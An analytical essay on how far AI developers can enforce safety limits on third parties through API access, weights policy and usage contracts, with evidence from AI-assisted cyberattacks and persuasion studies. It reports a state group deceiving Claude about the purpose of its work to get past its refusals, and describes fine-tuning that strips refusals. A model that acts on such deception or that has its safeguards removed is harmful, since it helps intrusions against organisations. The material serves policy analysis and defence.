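# Gating the release of AI models that write code and produce information: which safety limits developers can enforce on third parties

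## How a model comes to be used without its developer's safety limits

In March 2023, the week OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told ABC News he was particularly worried that such models could be used for large-scale disinformation and, now that they were getting better at writing computer code, for offensive cyberattacks. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) also reports his concern that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that "other people" would leave out some of the safety limits OpenAI applied. He thought society had a limited amount of time to work out how to react.

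A safety limit is any measure that stops a model from serving a harmful purpose. It may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter around the model, a rule for closing abusers' accounts or a prohibition in the terms of use. Altman's remark raises the questions of whether people should have to accept such limits to get access to a capable model, and which limits its developer can enforce on them. A gate is a condition that someone must meet before getting a model, one of its capabilities or the right to modify it.

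What a developer can enforce depends largely on who the "other people" are. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers...*, took them to be OpenAI's competitors, which is the natural reading, since Altman was talking about other creators. This case is difficult for anyone who wants to gate releases, because the conditions OpenAI attaches to its own models don't bind a company that trains a different one. But a model can also lose its limits after it leaves a developer that did add them, and in that case the developer has some influence.

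A model that writes working software may also write malicious software. "Information" is a vaguer term, but the kinds that matter for misuse are persuasive text at scale, such as propaganda and fake news articles, and hazardous instructions, such as how to make a bomb. Altman told ABC that ChatGPT would not give such instructions because of its safety measures. The interview also covered false statements that a chatbot makes by accident, but those are a fault in the model rather than misuse.

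Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. They also cite security analyses that describe malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations, though these analyses come from the AI companies. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

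### Where the limits sit, and who can reach them

OpenAI was using all four kinds of limit when Altman spoke. Its system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks, separates changes to the model itself from measures around it, such as monitoring and policies. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes those outer measures in more detail. Usage policies forbid certain activities. Separate models called classifiers label content as allowed or disallowed, and human reviewers check their work. OpenAI warns users who keep sending forbidden requests, may then suspend them temporarily, and in severe cases bans them.

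Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and change it. The only safety limits copied with the weights are the trained refusals, which are part of them. The copy does not include filters, which are separate programs on the server, account rules, which depend on customer records, or terms of use, which depend on a contract.

Five kinds of actor can be involved between a model's training and its harmful use. The developer trains the original model. A host runs it for others or distributes its files. A deployer builds a product on it, and a modifier changes it, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The end user types the request. Everyone except the developer is a third party, and one company often fills several roles. For example, OpenAI was both developer and host when it opened GPT-3 to outside companies in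 2020. Quizlet, a maker of study tools that joined the early trial, was a deployer.

### Five channels, from most control to least

A developer has the most control over its own product. Every ChatGPT request passes through OpenAI's servers, so the company can tighten a filter or close an account the same day.

An API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model, puts a deployer between the developer and the end user. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the developer can still monitor traffic, cap the number of requests, authenticate users and block them at any time. It has less control over the deployer's own safeguards. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The deployer writes a template with sample answers that decline other subjects,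 and places each user's question in it. The deployer can later rewrite the template, though OpenAI, the developer in this example, receives the prompts and could in theory notice the change.

Reselling a model through a cloud provider puts another company between the developer and the user. In September 2020, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's products and services, and continued to sell access through its own API (OpenAI, 2020). If a cloud provider runs a model on its own machines and bills its own customers, it controls the filter and holds the customer records, so the developer has to rely on its agreement with the provider.

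A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without holding its weights. They send in training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its servers. But research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) found that fine-tuning can strip refusals from closed models as well as open ones, though doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

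When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately outside the developer's servers, and train it further. The developer can include a filter, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that users who hold the model can trivially disable the filter. The developer also has no user accounts to close, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it cannot observe use from a central point or retract the model. It can look only for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions posted publicly. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that developers will in effect be unable to decommission products built on the weights.

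People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal computer. Some users of the large models will therefore turn to a hosting service, which can restore filters and account requirements. These limits apply only to that host's customers, and a customer who dislikes them can run the same model elsewhere.

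The table shows what happens to each limit in each channel and who can switch it off. The entries for cloud resale assume that the provider runs the servers, but individual agreements may divide the work differently.

| Channel | Trained refusals | Filters | Account rules | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Stay in place; only the developer can retrain the model | Stay in place; developer | Stay in place; developer | Bind the end user; developer can waive them |
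| Developer's API | Stay in place; only the developer can retrain the model | Developer's filters stay; the deployer can drop its own | Developer can cut off the deployer; the deployer manages its end users | Bind the deployer, which may fail to pass them on |
| Resale through a cloud | Stay in place unless the provider may alter the weights | Depend on the provider, which can switch them off | Depend on the provider, which holds the accounts | Bind the provider; reach customers through its contracts |
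| Fine-tuning service | May weaken; the modifier, through the training examples | Can stay in place; developer | Stay in place; developer | Bind the modifier; developer can waive them |
| Published weights | Travel with the file; any modifier can remove them | Optional; whoever runs the model | None, except at a host | Licence still applies; a user can ignore it unobserved |

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only technical safety limit that comes with them is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Beyond that, the developer relies on a licence and on the goodwill of the people who download the weights.

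### Four routes to a model without limits

The simplest route is for a deployer to break the developer's rules without changing the model. It may leave out safeguards it promised, or sell the product to people the terms exclude. The developer can detect this and stop it when the deployer uses the model through an API. If the weights are published, the deployer can run the model on its own machines without a filter, and the developer may never find out.

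A modifier goes further and removes the refusals from the model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that numerous open-weight models have been fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the number of text models with disabled safeguards in the thousands. These counts don't measure how many people use the altered models for harm, but they show that removal is not confined to laboratories. Once a modifier has posted an altered model, others can use it without knowing how to fine-tune.

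The third route is copying that the developer never authorised. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, first as a hosted version and then as downloadable weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, which left the company little time to learn from the first stage. A copier can also train a new model on the original's answers (distillation) and choose what the new model refuses to do. Contracts do little to stop people who never intended to keep them, so the developer needs security against theft and ways to detect or limit suspicious use against distillation.

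Finally, a rival may never add the limits, which is the case Altman was talking about. A developer cannot prevent this through anything it does to its own model, although it may influence rivals by example or by lobbying for a law. The rival may also publish its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. How much this matters depends on how far behind the rivals are. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. Gating one company's best model may therefore delay the unrestricted use of similar models by only months, unless the other companies gate theirs as well.

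### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI had met most of these problems before 2023. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (also called weights). According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). In the meantime, four research organisations studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners, some of them under a contract that forbade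 them to pass the model on.

During the nine months, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing the model. That lack of evidence deserves less weight than it got, because Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse mainly in public forums and concede that state-backed groups, which they considered the most likely to have the means and the motive, are hard to observe.

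By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A team with members at Brown University also published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid release strategy because motivated actors could reproduce the results. The staged release delayed the full model until November, after which OpenAI no longer restricted access to it.

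OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in June 2020 and offered the model only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily because it could adjust access after release. The decision was partly commercial, but it came with safety requirements that OpenAI could enforce. A deployer had to pass a review before its application went live. The review covered how open-ended the application was, who its end users were and how the deployer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also reserved the right to cut off applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", so deployers had to build and maintain their own limits to keep access to the model.

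*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public software. From their tests, the researchers judged that Codex did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development" at its capability level, but they expected stronger models to change that. For a model offered as a service, they suggested reviewing users, restricting use cases, monitoring, and limiting the rate of requests. They also warned that rate limits and abuse monitoring might improve more slowly than the models' capabilities. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind this kind of assessment. The method measures how complex a written specification a model can understand and turn into code, relative to human ability, and considers the technical,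 social, political and economic hazards that might follow. The result applies only to the model tested, so the developer has to repeat the assessment for each new model.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, named this approach "structured access" and developed a theory of it. The developer lets people interact with the model in controlled ways instead of handing it over. This requires use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Developers can build them into the software or the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses could vet its users instead of removing medicine from the training data. Use controls are not very effective without modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from escaping them by altering the model or building their own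 version.

Shevlane's argument for keeping the model on a server starts from the fact that a model file is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that shares only information has to choose how much to reveal, and users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they considered too often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes for it online. Users can also easily pass information on, and the developer can't take it back. Lending the tool avoids these problems because the developer can permit certain uses without handing over the model. By this standard, GPT-2's staged release was not structured access, because the smaller versions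 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

One objection to structured access is that it gives power to AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model does not spread power as people assume. Publishing lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over what others do with it, and the already powerful may gain the most. This point about publishing seems right but limited. The answer about outside rules depends on institutions that somebody still has to build, and Shevlane accepts that the developer decides until then.

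Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) write in *Position Paper* that the idea has nonetheless shaped both research and policy debate. They propose that developers decide separately which groups may sample from a model, inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it. They worry that nobody can retract a dangerous model once a developer publishes it, but also that too much restriction may hold up safety research and concentrate control over AI in a way that is also hard to undo. They found that most of the empirical evidence needed to weigh these risks against each other was missing.

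## What withholding access can prevent, for code and for information

Someone who cannot get a developer's best model for a harmful purpose can usually get another one. Withholding the best model therefore prevents less harm than people could have done with it. The quantity that matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with available tools. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much of that harm a gate avoids:

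*harm avoided = number of attempts × (success rate with the withheld model − success rate with the best substitute)*

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts to break into company networks. 120 of them (12%) would succeed with the withheld model, and 90 (9%) succeed with the best substitute. A gate that keeps all the attackers away from the withheld model therefore prevents 120 − 90 = 30 successful attacks.

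The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a better model may lead more people to try. Suppose a release raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,200. Attackers would then succeed 144 times instead of 90, so withholding the model would prevent 54 successful attacks. Of these, 30 would have come from people who would have tried anyway and 24 from newcomers (200 attempts at 12%).

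The formula also leaves out defenders, who lose the model too if the gate shuts everyone out. Suppose that defenders who have the withheld model can repair enough of their own weaknesses to cut attackers' success by a third, whichever model the attackers use. The results for 1,000 attempts would be:

| Who has the withheld model | Attackers' success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9% | 90 |
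| Attackers only | 12% | 120 |
| Both sides | 8% | 80 |
| Defenders only | 6% | 60 |

On these numbers, giving the model only to defenders is best, releasing it to everyone is second best, and withholding it from everyone is worst. Withholding it from everyone is better than a general release only if defenders would cut attackers' success by less than a quarter.

The formula also counts every success equally, so it undervalues a gate that stops a few very damaging attacks possible only with the better model. It describes a single moment, while substitutes keep improving. "Best substitute" has to mean the one attackers would choose given its price and the effort it takes, which may not be the most capable.

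### Attacks with a gated model and with a substitute

Public accounts of real attacks rarely make it possible to calculate both success rates, but they do show which models attackers use and what they accomplish with them.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group got past the model's refusals by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, but because the group was using a hosted model, Anthropic could still detect and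 disrupt the activity. The case is good evidence that a capable group will use a leading American model when it can, but it doesn't show how many of the intrusions would have failed with a weaker model.

A similar group can carry out attacks with a substitute, as a case from October 2026 shows. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on high-value targets by a group that the security company links to China. The group used a DeepSeek model, a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network defences. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

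Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, which would be a success rate of less than 5%. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), relying on the news site CyberScoop, puts the number of compromised targets at about 140, or roughly 70%, but this count includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence. The attackers' success rate with the substitute is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 15, and there is no figure for what they would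 have achieved with a withheld model.

The AI clearly added speed. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that one operator can probably now apply more techniques to more targets at once than is feasible by hand. The techniques were familiar. Microsoft, which has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups use ARTEX, also found that the tool introduces no new ones, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In the formula's terms, these attackers used a substitute mainly to increase the number of attempts, which gating better models does not prevent.

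ARTEX has no model of its own. Its users can connect it to Claude or OpenAI's GPT models as easily as to Chinese ones, so their choice indicates which models they prefer. In an alert of 13 November 2026, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI said Chinese models were the most widely used on the attackers' systems it had analysed. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap and had few visible safety limits.

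The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had given a similar explanation in August. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the firm's researchers think Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safety limits much harder to get past. The hackers also avoid Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and TeamT5 believes this is because of the cost of running it. Safety limits on American models therefore seem to push attackers towards weaker ones. Even so, TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing work to AI. This is one firm's count, and other things may have changed at the same time.

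The substitutes are also drawing in new attackers. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. It cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal data of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thinks an individual based in China was probably responsible for these attacks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The developer of ARTEX withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies continue to circulate. Withholding the best models can therefore no longer prevent unskilled attackers from carrying out this kind of attack.

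### How far the substitutes trail

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the hacking abilities of open-weight models lag 4 to 7 months behind those of closed models, whose weights stay private. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

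The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest suit someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.AI in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

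The upper end comes from simulated company networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI normally ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

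Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, puts the lag of open-weight models across all abilities at about four months.

Marginal risk depends on the difference in success rates, which a lag in months does not measure. A four-month lag can mean a large difference when the best models are improving quickly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

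By August 2026, the next open-weight leader, Kimi K3, still had a much lower success rate on difficult attacks than the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. Its safety limits did not interfere with the task.

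For easier attacks, price may matter more than the difference in ability. By AISI's figures, a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro succeeds even one time in 20, this attacker has little reason to pay for Opus 4.5, and withholding access to it would not prevent the attack. But repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

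Developers' decisions can widen or narrow the lag. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies believe this has helped Chinese models narrow the gap at lower cost. If they are right, letting anyone query a hosted model gradually improves the substitutes for it, which a developer can avoid by withholding the model altogether.

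Developers also face pressure to limit what they release. In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese developers were reducing the offensive abilities of their models after the government proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Tencent had cut such functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

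These decisions could leave attackers with worse substitutes than AISI's trend suggests, but not worse than the ones available now, because people keep the models they have downloaded. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues against an American ban on open-weight models because most of the capable ones are Chinese, so a ban would leave attackers with their best substitutes. That description was fair in September, but it will be less accurate if the leading Chinese companies keep withholding weights or removing abilities.

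### What defenders can do with the time

If a substitute lags behind the withheld model, withholding access prevents attacks only until the substitute catches up. Suppose, in another invented example, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and that their success rate is initially three percentage points lower with the substitute. If that gap closes steadily over six months, withholding access prevents 30 successful attacks a month at first and none by the end, or about 90 in total. It does more good if defenders use those months to become harder to attack.

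AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safety limits. A software maker can use such a model to find flaws in its code, then repair them and send out the repairs before attackers have a model that finds the same flaws. This is the reasoning behind restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.AI took a similar precaution with its open-weight model GLM-5.3, warning organisations of vulnerabilities before it published the model in August.

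An FBI official said in July 2026 that the bureau had not yet seen criminals exploit, at scale, the kind of flaws that Anthropic's Mythos models find, though it expected them to. But FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* also reports Anthropic's finding that less capable models could identify and exploit vulnerabilities in the same way. For some flaws, withholding a model may therefore give defenders less time than other models need to catch up with it.

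Most measures that security agencies and companies recommend do not require an advanced model. CrowdStrike advises organisations to replace keys and passwords after any suspected leak, patch internet-facing equipment, and install monitoring software on every machine. The FBI also advises them to list all their internet-facing systems, including forgotten ones, and limit what each application may do. Monitoring is especially useful against the current tools because they generate so much traffic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says they "trade stealth for speed", but it expects that later tools may be quieter.

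It is doubtful that organisations will do this in four to seven months. The group that CrowdStrike investigated attacked a Greek government body using authentication keys from a file dated 2022, and the owner had probably not replaced those keys in the four years since. A few months' notice does much less for an organisation that has not dealt with a leak from 2022 than for a software company with a security team and early access to the model.

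### What AI adds to persuasion

Experiments on persuasion have compared different models on the same task, a comparison that the formula requires and the cyber incidents lack. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

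Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Post-training, the training after the main run that shapes a model's behaviour, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

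The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive. This small open-weight model has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At every turn it drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one that a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicted would change the listener's mind most. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added an average of only 0.63 points to the commercial models' effect.

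This is the best evidence that small models suffice for political persuasion, but the model that scored the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, and the training conversations required tens of thousands of exchanges with real people. An open-weight model could probably do the scoring by now, though that is a guess. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was still the most persuasive model in the experiments, at 11.76 points. If the two results are comparable, someone who had to use the improved small model instead would lose about a quarter of the effect.

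*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The models also shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over a control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had experience of fundraising for that charity.

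The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the effect very well. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

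All the persuading models in these experiments were closed, so the results are not direct evidence about substitutes. But if a large number of claims persuades people, whether or not the claims are true, a small model that writes quickly and makes things up is at less of a disadvantage in persuasion than in almost any other task.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If small models' effects fade at the same rate, the gap of nearly three points between the best model and the improved small one would shrink to about 0.4.

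### Does a gate matter less for information than for code?

These findings suggest that withholding the best models delays cyberattacks but does little against disinformation. The strongest reason to believe this is that heavier use can make up for a weaker model in persuasion but not in difficult hacking. A propagandist whose model is three-quarters as persuasive can hold a third more conversations and shift opinion by the same total amount. Running the model again may gain an attacker nothing if it stalls at step 11 of a 32-step attack.

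There is a good case against both halves of the claim. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 relied on known techniques, leaked keys and unpatched machines, and cheap Chinese models were enough for the attackers, so restricting access to better models would have made little difference. Such restrictions mainly delay attacks that need newly discovered flaws or long sequences of steps without human help. Those attacks may be the most damaging, but so far they are a small part of what investigators have reported.

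On the information side, the propagandist may be unable to find a third more listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services and social platforms check who their users are, and that few people outside a paid study will argue politics with a stranger for 14 minutes. If listeners are scarce, each conversation matters more, and so does the quality of the model. The fading of the effect offers limited reassurance, because a campaign can time its conversations for the week before an election. The 2025 finding that post-training matters more than size means that a small model can catch up with an older large one, but also that a developer could use better methods to pull ahead again.

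Even so, if propagandists are limited mainly by how many people they can reach, the platforms that control access to those people can do more about disinformation than model developers can. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that people's exposure to messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message. Removing fake accounts would cut off a propagandist's audience, while restricting access to the best models would reduce the propagandist's effect by perhaps a quarter, based on the 2025 figures.

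Reports on real influence operations cannot yet show whether small models suffice for such operations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite accounts of covert operations that use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. AI developers also publish reports on the operations they discover, but these leave out propagandists who run a small model on their own computers.

None of this applies to instructions for making weapons, the other kind of harmful information. A mistake in one step can ruin the result, as in a long cyberattack, and a large number of confident false claims is useless. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology by up to 60%, and that they are increasingly able to help with laboratory work in real time. If the substitutes are noticeably worse at these tasks, withholding the best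 models could prevent a good deal of harm, even though their output is only text.

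## Terms of use and licences: rules passed on by contract

A developer that releases a model can still make people agree to rules before they use it. This costs little and applies to every customer at once, so most large developers do it. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 developers in 2024 and found that bans on malware and disinformation were common. The policies varied widely in detail. Stability AI listed more than 45 prohibited uses, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi prohibited little more than harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people with its Falcon 180B model.

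### From the usage policy to the end user

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "malicious or abusive cyber activity", political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids a longer list of computer attacks, including creating or distributing "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code".

Anthropic's rules on political use are now narrower than OpenAI's. Klyman found in 2024 that both companies banned campaigning. Anthropic eased its ban in September 2025 after users said the ban also limited legitimate work, according to the company's *Usage Policy Update*. A candidate's staff can now use Claude to write an honest leaflet, but nobody may use it to run fake accounts or hide who is paying for a message.

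Whether someone has broken these rules depends on facts outside the conversation. A network's owner and an intruder can both ask Claude to look for weaknesses in the network, but only the intruder breaks Anthropic's rule, which covers work "without authorization of the system owner". Similarly, a campaign can publish a leaflet under its own name or post the same text under the names of 500 invented voters. A contract can distinguish between these cases because it governs what people do with a model's answers, whereas a filter can only check the text. This is the main advantage of contracts over technical limits, but the developer still has to find out what the customer did.

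Suppose a company sells a marketing assistant built on Claude, and one of its clients wants to use the assistant to run fake supporter accounts before an election. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for business customers, make the usage policy part of the agreement and apply it to "Customer and its Users". The company is responsible for all activity under its account and must answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the model. If Anthropic reasonably believes that "Customer or any User" is violating the policy, it may suspend the company's access without first proving the violation to a court or an arbitrator.

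OpenAI's May 2025 contract similarly requires that a customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" break its policies. If an end user breaks them, OpenAI can ask the deployer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it itself if the deployer is slow to act. OpenAI can also cut off a deployer that violates the policies. A newer version of the contract took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of that version, still lists policy violations among the grounds for suspension.

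Both contracts make the deployer responsible for its users but let it decide how to control them. The clauses on end users do not require the deployer to check identities or read conversations. A deployer could copy the developer's prohibitions into its own terms and do nothing more until someone complains. Some duties are more specific, such as Anthropic's requirement that any consumer chatbot disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A deployer whose chatbot poses as a human voter therefore breaks the policy regardless of what the chatbot argues for.

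Suspension is the sanction deployers have most reason to fear, because it can shut down their whole product on the day it happens. By contrast, Anthropic's terms cap most damages between the two companies at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a deployer that spent $40,000 in that period would owe at most $40,000 for Anthropic's own losses. The cap does not cover the deployer's duty to defend Anthropic against other people's claims caused by a violation.

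OpenAI also gives deployers a smaller financial reason to keep safety limits on. It promises to cover API customers against copyright claims over the model's output. Under its *Service Terms*, customers lose this protection if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

Large buyers can negotiate away the developer's right to suspend them for breaking the rules. The US General Services Administration approved a government version of OpenAI's services agreement on 30 April 2026. It keeps the prohibitions word for word but removes OpenAI's right to suspend a customer for breaking them. OpenAI may suspend access only when the law requires it or to deal with a "Security Emergency", and only for as long as reasonably necessary. If OpenAI accused an agency of breaking the rules, it would have to use the federal procedure for contract disputes and keep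 supplying the service in the meantime.

Anthropic also states that it may adapt its restrictions for some government customers. Klyman warned in 2024 that private companies, such as weapons manufacturers, can obtain exceptions too. The developer and its clients then know what the contract allows, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy applies.

### What the developer can see of a deployer's users

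Requests from a deployer's product reach the developer under the deployer's account. Suppose a homework app has 200,000 users, and one asks for malware. The developer can read the request and knows which company sent it, but it doesn't know which user typed it unless the deployer labels each user's requests. It also can't tell whether it banned that user from its own chatbot last week. A person who divides a project among three apps looks like three unrelated people, each asking for something less suspicious than the whole project.

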